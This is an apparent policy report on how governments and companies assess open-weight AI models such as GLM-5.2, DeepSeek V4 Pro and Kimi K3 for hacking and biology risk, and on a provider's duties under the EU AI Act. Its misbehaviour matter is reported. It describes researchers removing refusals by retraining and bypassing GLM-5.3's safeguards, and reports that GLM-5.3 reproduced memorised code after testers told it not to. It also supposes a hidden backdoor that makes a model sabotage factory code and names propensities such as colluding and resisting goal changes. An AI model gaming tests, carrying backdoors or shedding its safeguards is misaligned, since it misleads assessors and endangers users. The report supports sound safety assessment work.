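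CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and didn't test Z.ai's online service or copies hosted by other companies. It warns that results on those services may differ, especially for safeguards, because a host can add filters that aren't in the weights. If a regulator wants to know how safe Z.ai's paid service is, it has to test that service as well.

Hosts can also affect capability tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security had to settle on a single route to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, after problems with a different provider. An assessor who runs their own copy of the model avoids this problem.

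### Bringing out the most the model can do

The choice of test can greatly change how dangerous a model appears. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reports that in 2025 the American research organisation MITRE gave DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice test on offensive hacking, and the model got more than 90% of the answers right. When CAISI gave the same model practical hacking tasks, it solved 16.7% of one set (Cybench) and 26.7% of another (CVE-Bench).

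For practical tasks, the model needs software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The assessor also has to set a budget. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 up to a million "weighted tokens" for each of its harder hacking challenges, calculated as

*W* = *O* + 0.23*U* + 0.02*T*,

where *O* is the number of tokens the model writes, *U* the number of different tokens it reads and *T* the total it reads, including repeats. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the total grows quickly, but rereading is cheap. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 400,000 different ones and processes 20 million in all uses 792,000 weighted tokens and stays within the limit. A criminal with more money could carry on past it.

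UK AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. The people who know best how to get good results from a model usually work for its developer.

### Removing the safeguards

An open-weight model's main safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests, and users can often undo that training easily. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that such a model is safe.

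GLM-5.2's refusals were inconsistent. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because CAISI used only prompts and did not remove the model's own safeguards.

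Anthropic researchers testing GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, made an altered version that refused less and could still do most of its normal work, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also got past the unaltered model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

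Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it benefits from that comparison. But the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anyone can download the weights and check either result.

#### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

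Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals and also train it to be better at dangerous work, so an assessor who only removes the refusals may underestimate the risk. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it examined this risk by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

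Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

An outsider can download the same weights but would struggle to repeat the study, because OpenAI had its own training software, specialists and test sets, and could compare the result with its closed models. OpenAI also knew that it had filtered some hazardous biology material out of the training data, which nobody could have learned from the weights alone.

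The study estimates what a team with OpenAI's skills could do in 2025. Training methods improve and the weights remain available, so "worst-case" is a little strong. The comparison with existing open-weight models can also miss a gradual rise in risk, because even if each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of such releases can add up to a large increase.

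Open-weight models have since improved a lot. In late 2025, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the Cybench tasks in CAISI's tests, ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking at 40%, though it was behind on CVE-Bench. By July 2026, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February. OpenAI's findings about gpt-oss are weak evidence about models at that level. Each needs its own worst-case test, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI included one in its published work on GLM-5.2. Anthropic's work with an altered GLM-5.3 comes closer, but it shows how much ability remains after the refusals are removed, rather than how much a determined attacker could add.

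### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Comparing an open-weight model with closed models helps a regulator judge how much difference publishing the weights makes. If a closed model has had the same abilities for months, defenders may have used it to find and fix weaknesses before anyone could run an open-weight equivalent without safeguards.

CAISI's capability tests switch off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, so they compare only the models' abilities. Comparing the open-weight model without safeguards to the closed model as sold is more relevant to the actual risk.

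CAISI combines results from many tests with item response theory, a method developed for marking exams. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*<sub>*j*</sub>, and the chance of success is

*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *δ*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>).

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Today. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 200-point lead multiplies the odds by 10<sup>200/400</sup>, or about 3.2. On a task that Kimi K2.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 76% of the time.

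The method gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can score the same as one that is average at both. CAISI therefore calculates a separate score for cyber tasks. UK AISI instead looks for the closed model whose results are most similar.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The table gives the main government test results from late 2025 to September 2026.

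| Open-weight model | Tester and date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, November 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | Best Chinese model at release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on practical cyber and software tasks overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | Nine tests in five areas | About eight months behind the frontier, similar to GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Overall, with a separate cyber score | Overall similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025); cyber similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
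| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | Four to seven months behind |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the leading closed models |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September 2026, as reported by The Straits Times | Cyber only | Most capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind |

#### UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months

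UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from problems for people with some technical background to those for specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on this test is therefore probably more than seven months, longer than the headline estimate.

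UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. When a model stalls, the result also doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The institute warns against applying the estimate beyond cyber capabilities, so the estimate isn't evidence about biological weapons or loss of control.

In UK AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones. In July 2026, the institute couldn't say whether open-weight models would match the large jump that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have come close soon afterwards. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos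 Preview was about four months older, which fits CAISI's estimate of the lag.

#### What ten runs can show about Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack, and it completed the attack once. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The simulation had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker.

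One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but ten runs give a poor estimate of how often it would succeed. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.3% to 45%. This uncertainty matters little to an attacker who can keep trying, but a lot to someone estimating how many attacks would succeed.

The joint report also gives GLM-5.2 24% on the ExploitBench hacking test. CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. Neither report explains the difference, which may come from the set-up or how each counted partial success. The difference is much smaller than the gap to Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in the earlier report, but it is a reason not to rank models on differences of two or three points.

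### Memorised answers and unknown training data

Outsiders usually can't check whether test questions were in a model's training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in CAISI's tests. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and hasn't published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The larger gap on the unpublished test may mean that GLM-5.2 had seen more of the public problems, although the tests also measure different skills.

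Irregular found that, in one set of tests, GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An assessor who only counted correct answers would have overestimated the model's skill on those tasks.

Memorisation doesn't fully explain the open-weight models' hacking skills, though. A Security tested models on new web applications that it had built with hidden flaws, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. None of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI beat them. The test was small, was run by a company that sells such tools, and didn't include every leading closed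 model.

New or unpublished questions are the best protection against memorisation. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, has developed one such test with CAISI. FedScoop reports that it contains 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, and that Scale has kept them private. Outsiders can't inspect private questions, however, so they have to trust the tester instead of the developer.

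Having the weights helps a little in checking whether a model has memorised published answers. An assessor can compare the probability the model gives to a published answer with the probability it gives to a paraphrase. If the published wording gets a much higher probability, the model was probably trained on it. However, the model may also have learned the answer from a translation or summary, which this check would miss.

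#### What filtering changes

The training data also affects how dangerous a model can become after release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several small, 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed text that could help someone make biological weapons from the training data.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous material and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of biological text. Safeguards added after training had failed much sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

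The researchers could draw these conclusions because they had trained otherwise similar models with and without the filter. An assessor with only the finished weights can't make that comparison. If the model does badly on a biology test, it may never have learned the material, or the assessor may have failed to get it to show what it knows. The assessor can train the model on the missing subject and see how quickly it learns, but this training is slow, expensive and hazardous in itself.

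CAISI's biology test doesn't establish how much danger GLM-5.2 poses, because it measures how often and in how much detail the model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions could do badly on this test while posing less danger than one that refuses but is capable of giving correct instructions.

*Deep Ignorance* does not establish how well filtering training data works in much larger models, which might infer the missing knowledge from related material. In July 2026, UK AISI listed measures taken during training among the ways to reduce the risk from open weights, but concluded that no current approach guarantees safety.

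#### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warns that their behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The committee also wants to promote American alternatives, but some evidence supports this concern. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic.

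An assessor who had tested only in English would have missed most of this. The EU has 24 official languages, and a European assessment of manipulation risk should cover at least the most widely spoken ones. With open weights, the assessor can add a language later without asking for access again.

### The EuroSafeAI index

The government reports describe their methods, but many of their tests are private. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) published the code, data and results for *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Their EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, covers the four risks in the Code with 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks. It gives each of 18 open-weight and closed models a safety score from 0 to 100.

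Public questions may be in the training data, so the researchers exclude answers to the original wording from the final score. Instead, they use four kinds of variation, such as a paraphrase or a change from formal to casual language. They also place each request in a realistic setting with invented documents and some pressure to comply. The worst-case score is based on a model's lowest result for each question across all these versions.

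| Model | Original questions | Varied questions | Realistic settings | Average of varied and realistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
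| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro looks reasonably cautious on the original questions but does much worse in realistic settings. An assessor using only the published benchmarks would have missed this.

Some of the fall in the worst-case column is arithmetic. If a model behaves safely 90% of the time and its answers to five versions of a question are independent, all five will be safe only 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of the time. The worst-case score is still informative because someone who wants a harmful answer can also ask several times.

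Users of the index can decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. For a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the combined score is

*s*<sup>1−*w*</sup> × (100 − *c*)<sup>*w*</sup>.

If two models both have a safety score of 80 but have capability scores of 20 and 50, then with *w* at 0.5 the weaker model gets 80 and the stronger one about 63. Giving the stronger model a lower score makes sense because a more capable model can do more harm, but the capability score comes from a general index and doesn't show whether the model is good at biology or hacking.

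The index is least reliable for harmful manipulation. A human reviewer found that 83% of a sample of rewritten questions kept the original harm, but only four of the eight paraphrased manipulation questions did. With so few questions, the true share could be quite different.

A more basic limit for open-weight models is that, without the capability weighting, the score measures how a model behaves with its refusals in place. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same average score, but anyone can retrain gpt-oss to stop refusing, while OpenAI controls the weights of Sol. The index is useful for choosing a model for a customer service system, but much less useful for assessing what would happen if someone set out to misuse the weights.

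Emmerson and colleagues don't present the index as a measure of legal compliance. Some users may miss its limits, since only ten of the 21 people in their user study said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Cost, speed and the choice of tester

Running an existing test on an open-weight model can be cheap. UK AISI estimates that one long run of The Last Ones, which uses a simulated network, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. The institute used other providers, so its costs may have differed. Building the simulated network, hiring people who can interpret the results and retraining a large model are probably much more expensive.

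Public bodies also have to decide which models to test and when to publish the results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

When the US government published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That statement is a good reason to want a second opinion from another country, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

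The best time to test is before the weights are public, when the developer can still withhold them. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model became available as a service and four days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and their overall cyber estimate rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, which let assessors test the model as thoroughly as they liked but meant that nobody could recall it.

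## Assessing risk as a provider that did not train the model

While an outside assessor can finish by listing what they couldn't find out, a provider must also decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and explain that decision to the AI Office. This is hardest for a provider that didn't train the model.

In this invented example, Maasveld is a Dutch software company with 90 employees and an annual turnover of €20 million. It sells an assistant to factories. The assistant writes and runs code, and is built on an open-weight model called Heron. Heron's developer is outside the EU and its licence clearly excludes the EU market, so Maasveld is the model's provider. The developer's model card (a short public description of the model) gives the training compute as 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations, which triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Maasveld has signed the Code, runs the assistant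 on its own servers and has had no contact with the developer.

If Maasveld hadn't signed the Code, the duties in the Act would still apply to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) would require it to explain how its own measures meet those duties, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with the Code's, so the Code would still be a useful checklist. Maasveld could also expect more requests for information.

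### What Maasveld can do alone

The table sorts the main duties by whether Maasveld can carry them out without the developer. The numbers in brackets refer to the Code's measures, as they appear on the Future of Life Institute's site.

| Duty | Without the developer | What Maasveld lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks and write scenarios (2.1, 2.2) | Can do | The developer's records of incidents and near misses |
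| Run lighter tests during training (1.2) | Cannot do | Any access to Heron before its release |
| Review the training data (an example in 3.1) | Cannot do | The data |
| Evaluate the finished model (3.2) | Can do | Past results, and proof that Heron hadn't seen the test questions |
| Model how harm could come about (3.3) | Can do | Nothing essential |
| Estimate probability and severity (3.4) | Can do in part | Evidence of how training shaped Heron's behaviour, and records of other people's use |
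| Describe the model and its training (7.1) | Can do in part | Details of the training method and data |
| Compare the model with safeguards and fully elicited (7.3) | Can do | The developer's helpful-only version and its experience with the model |
| Describe the safeguards and their limits (7.3) | Can do in part | An account of the safeguards the developer built in |
| Write the technical documentation (Annex XI of the Act) | Can do in part | Most of the training record |
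| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53 of the Act) | Cannot do | The data |

Maasveld needs little help to identify the risks. The Code specifies four and, to help providers find others, lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other factors, such as the tools a model can use. Maasveld can test Heron's capabilities and knows which tools its assistant provides. The propensities are harder to assess. They include resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other models, and Heron might have either tendency without showing it in a test.

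#### Training data and testing

Maasveld cannot review Heron's training data, but this doesn't put it in breach of Measure 3.1. The measure requires background information about the risk and lists reviewing training data as one of eight example methods. Maasveld can use others, such as literature reviews, expert interviews and databases of past incidents.

Those methods won't reveal whether someone tampered with the data. The Code does require signatories to check training data for tampering, to protect against sabotage by insiders. But that check is one of the security measures, which apply only until a model's weights are public. A company that takes over a public model from a developer it doesn't know therefore has no firm duty to check for tampering, although it has more reason to worry about it than the developer did.

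With the weights, Maasveld can run the evaluations in Measure 3.2 and hire outsiders to repeat them. Under the Code, these evaluations should have internal validity, meaning that flaws in the method haven't distorted the result. A developer can help show this by keeping test questions out of the training data. Some test authors put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find and remove them. Maasveld can check whether Heron completes the string. If it does, Heron was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. If it doesn't, Heron may still have been trained on a copy of the questions without the string.

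#### Estimating the risk

For risk modelling, Maasveld has to work out the steps by which Heron could contribute to a disaster, such as an attack on a chemical plant. Maasveld knows factories well, so it may do this better than the developer would.

Measure 3.4 then calls for an estimate of probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a description such as "moderate", so Maasveld can always produce one even when data is missing, though it may be very uncertain. Maasveld can measure Heron's capabilities and see how its own customers use the model, but it knows much less about other people's copies. It probably can't leave those copies out of the estimate, because the Code defines the use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors".

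#### The Model Report and the technical documentation

Measure 7.1 requires only a high-level description of how the developer trained the model and on what data. A good model card might be enough, but one that says only "a diverse mixture of public and licensed data" would not be. The measure also requires the provider to state which principles the model should follow. Maasveld can describe its own instructions to Heron, but the developer may have trained Heron to put other principles first, and Maasveld would have to test Heron to find out.

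Maasveld can make the comparison in Measure 7.3 by testing its assistant with the filters on, then testing a copy of Heron that it has retrained to stop refusing. The difference shows only how well the filters protect the assistant, so a reassuring result would not apply to downloaded copies of Heron, which come without the filters.

The technical documentation is a bigger problem. According to the European Commission, it covers the model's architecture, training process, computing resources and energy consumption, and the data used for training, testing and validation. Maasveld can read the architecture from the files, take the compute from the model card and roughly estimate the energy consumption. It has only what the developer chose to publish about the training process and the data. Yet Article 53(1) of the Act requires the documentation to contain all the information in Annex XI "at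 a minimum".

Maasveld must also publish a summary of training content it has never seen. The developer has no duty to publish one for Heron, so Maasveld may have no existing summary to copy.

### Whether a large modifier answers for the whole model

If Maasveld instead chooses a model whose developer does supply the EU, and trains it further with more than a third of the original compute, Maasveld becomes the provider of the modified version. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible for compliance when someone modifies a model. Recital 109 partly answers this by stating that a modifier's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning".

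Orrick's earlier note, *EU Commission* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* both read the guidelines as requiring the modifier to document only its own change. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that both the original provider and the modifier may need to comply.

As a modifier, Maasveld could therefore complete its technical documentation and training summary from its own records. A company that heavily retrains a model already documented by another provider can even have less to document than one that downloads Heron and changes nothing, because nobody has documented Heron.

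It is less clear whether the limit also applies to the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Recital 109 refers to the obligations of providers of general-purpose models without distinguishing documentation from risk assessment, which supports letting a modifier assess only the change. But the Commission's guidelines apply the recital to the documentation, copyright policy and training summary. For systemic risk, they require the modifier to meet the duties in Article 55 and don't repeat the limit.

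The broader duty makes more sense, because a change often can't be assessed separately from the model. For example, the original developer might filter dangerous biology papers out of the training data, and a modifier might then add a large collection of biology papers. The danger comes from combining the knowledge in the papers with the model's ability to plan experiments, so the modifier has to test the whole modified model.

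The Code lets a signatory reuse parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate instead of repeating everything. A modifier could try to rely on this, but it has no automatic right to see the original provider's Model Report. If the original provider signed the Code, the AI Office will have that report and can fill some of the gaps itself, but the Office has no such report for Heron.

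A modifier that has the weights can do the remaining duties about as well as Maasveld can with Heron. It can review the data it added but not the original data, and can only partly describe how the original developer trained the model. The documents that providers must give to companies building AI systems on their models may help somewhat. According to the European Commission, these include the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to select it.

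The two cases can also overlap. If Maasveld retrained Heron heavily and had to document only its changes, nobody would have to document the original model. Maasveld is better regarded as the provider of both versions, because the exclusion of the EU already makes it responsible for Heron.

### Filling the gaps

#### Contracts with the developer

The developer's own records would help Maasveld most. An agreement to share them should cover:

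- how the developer trained Heron, and on what data;
- all its test results, including unfavourable ones, and how it obtained them;
- the safeguards it built in and their known weaknesses;
- prompt warning of any incident or newly discovered capability;
- permission to pass the material to the AI Office.

The Code's recital on cooperation supports such agreements, as long as they protect sensitive information proportionately. But it states what signatories recognise, and the companies it says they should cooperate with are licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers. Heron's developer is upstream of Maasveld and has no duties for the model in Europe. It could ask for a high price or ignore the letter.

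The licence creates another difficulty, which the guidelines don't address. It forbids using Heron in Europe, so Maasveld needs the developer's permission to sell its assistant lawfully. If the developer gave that permission, it would no longer exclude the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way" and would probably become the provider itself. A developer that excluded the EU to avoid these duties has a strong reason to refuse. It could send Maasveld the documents without lifting the exclusion, which would improve Maasveld's evidence, but Maasveld would still be breaking the licence.

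A modifier of a model already supplied in the EU is in a better position, because the original developer has already accepted the duties for its own version and must write most of the relevant documents anyway. The modifier should ask for access to those documents before paying for the training. By contrast, the original provider of a high-risk AI system must help a new provider, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that this duty can apply to companies otherwise outside the high-risk rules.

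#### Model cards and substitute tests

A model card is free to read, but Maasveld can't check most of what it contains. Maasveld can repeat the published tests on the weights, as government testers have done with other open-weight models. Matching scores would be some reason to trust the rest of the card, though a developer can report its scores accurately and still describe its data badly. Maasveld's Model Report should distinguish its own measurements from claims copied from the card.

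Substitute tests work best when Maasveld can directly measure what the missing record would only have helped it predict. For example, it doesn't need to know which chemistry papers Heron was trained on if it can test Heron on chemistry. Substitute tests work badly for rare or hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that makes Heron insert a flaw into factory software whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

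Maasveld can instead design the assistant so that its safety doesn't depend on finding such a backdoor. It could assume that Heron might sabotage code, run everything in an isolated environment and have an engineer approve any change before it reaches a machine. This would reduce the risk from the assistant even if Maasveld never learned how the developer trained Heron, but it wouldn't protect anyone else who uses the weights.

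#### A wider safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory divides each risk into measurable tiers, based at least on capabilities, and decides how it will use them to judge what is acceptable. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, notes that providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't relax it when a release is due. A signatory must also add a safety margin for weaknesses in its assessment, possible failures of its safeguards and later gains in capability.

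The Code doesn't give a formula for the margin, but a simple one shows how missing information can affect it. Suppose Maasveld finds the cyber risk acceptable only if Heron would solve less than 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. In its own test, Heron solves 48 of 400, or 12%. Let *U* be the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, *k* an allowance for what better elicitation might achieve, and *T* the threshold. Maasveld then accepts the risk only if

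*U* × *k* < *T*.

With 400 tasks, *U* is about 15.6%, using the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate such intervals. Maasveld has little experience with Heron, so it sets *k* at 1.5, which gives a result of about 23%, above the threshold. If the developer shared its methods and results, Maasveld might be able to justify a *k* of 1.2. The same test would then be enough, because the result would be about 19%, below the threshold.

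Maasveld could also test Heron on more tasks. With *k* still at 1.5, *U* would have to be below 13.3%. If Heron kept solving 12% of the tasks, Maasveld would need about 2,500 tasks to get *U* that low. Having the developer's records could reduce that number by more than 2,000.

This only works if Maasveld has some basis for choosing *k*. It can look at how much other models' scores have risen with better elicitation. It has no comparable basis for a hidden trigger or a tendency that Heron conceals, so any margin for those would be a guess.

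#### Not placing the model on the market

If the risk still isn't acceptable, Maasveld can, under Measure 4.2, add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the assistant. These steps apply only to its own service, and it can't recall Heron.

Maasveld could also replace Heron with a model whose developer supplies the EU. Maasveld would then be responsible for the assistant and the developer for the model, and the developer would have the training record. For a company of 90 people, this is probably cheaper than trying to reconstruct someone else's work. Alternatively, Maasveld could compare Heron with an accepted reference model, but it would need a lot of information about that model too.

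### Whether missing information excuses a duty

Maasveld may still have gaps after trying all of this. Its lawyers could argue that a provider need only do what it reasonably can with the information it has. A stricter regulator could reply that a provider cannot call a risk acceptable without the evidence to judge it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most important provisions on these models have more than one reasonable interpretation.

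#### The case for an excuse

The text that best supports Maasveld is the rule in Appendix 3.5 of the Code that lets a signatory proceed without external evaluators if it can't find any, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty. The drafters considered a provider that lacks important evidence, and they required extra caution rather than forbidding it to proceed. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 also allows for imperfect assessments.

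Maasveld could also cite the principle of proportionality in the Code's third recital, under which the level of detail in documentation and reporting should be proportionate to the systemic risks. Small and medium-sized companies can also shorten their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints" and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations.

These arguments are weaker than the one from Appendix 3.5. The third recital weighs the effort against the model's risks rather than the company's budget, so it helps Maasveld little if Heron is dangerous. The relief for small companies is meant to address a shortage of staff and money, but Maasveld's problem is that someone else has the training record, which would also be a problem for a company with 9,000 employees.

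#### The case against one

Measure 4.2 provides the strongest textual support for the opposing view. Under it, signatories "will only proceed" if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and a company that doesn't know whether a risk is acceptable has not made that determination.

The wording of other measures supports this, since the drafters evidently allowed for gaps in a Signatory's knowledge where they wanted to. Signatories report serious incidents "to the best of their knowledge" and describe how a model fits into AI systems "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Measure 7.1 has no such qualification for the account of training, and Measure 4.2 has none for the decision to proceed.

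The Code's seventh recital also invokes the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data" prevents a complete assessment. This offers limited guidance here, because the recital seems to concern gaps in scientific knowledge, whereas Heron's training record exists and the developer is keeping it private. The recital's only specific conclusion is that signatories should consider future trends when they identify risks.

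#### How the two fit together

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code, on who manages risk inside a company. Its method, which is also useful here, is to consider the text's wording, context and purpose, along with the principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a rule should have practical effect).

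Maasveld is treated as the provider so that all general-purpose models used in the EU comply with the Act. If missing information excused Maasveld from its duties, a developer could shield a model from much of the required scrutiny by adding one sentence to the licence. But *effet utile* is also an argument against the strictest reading, because it would be strange to make Maasveld responsible for Heron if no company in its position could ever comply.

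Whether missing information excuses Maasveld seems to depend on the duty. It probably doesn't excuse incomplete technical documentation, so Maasveld would remain in breach until it gets the information. The AI Office can consider Maasveld's efforts to get it, given the guidelines' promise of a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". Incomplete answers to formal requests can lead to fines, and it isn't clear whether an honest "the developer won't tell us" counts as incomplete, so Maasveld should answer such requests carefully.

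A missing fact matters to the risk decision only if it could change the result. Maasveld may not need to know what was in the training data to show that Heron's hacking ability is below its threshold. Loss of control will be harder to assess, because tests may not reveal what Heron's training taught it to do in other situations.

A provider should also have to show that it tried to get the missing information. Otherwise, it could reduce its obligations by asking fewer questions. As evidence, Maasveld could keep its letters to the developer, the replies, and the results of the tests it used in place of the missing information.

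Maasveld also argues that Heron is already public, so stopping the assistant wouldn't remove any copies. That is true, but the assistant would bring Heron into factories that might never have used it and let it run code there. The AI Office is also wary of arguments based on how little risk a product adds. In July 2026 it told signatories that they could use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Maasveld would have a better case if it limited what the assistant could do and showed that those limits would hold even if Heron behaved badly.

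## Judging a claim that a model is as safe as an earlier one

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model adds no material risk over a "safe reference model" that the signatory has already shown to be acceptable. Several duties then no longer apply. The claim covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for cyber offence and still be subject to all of those duties for biological weapons.

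Campos (2025), who founded the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, illustrates the purpose in *The EU Code of Practice* with Anthropic's Opus (large), Sonnet (medium) and Haiku (small), which belong to one family. If Anthropic trained all three at once and showed that Opus was safe, it would have little extra to do for the other two, as long as they had similar safeguards. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a smaller model from the same family is unlikely to be more dangerous. But Appendix 2 doesn't require the models to be from the same family, and the reference model can in principle come from another company.

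### What the claim saves

The table lists the duties that the claim removes, based on the text on the Future of Life Institute's site.

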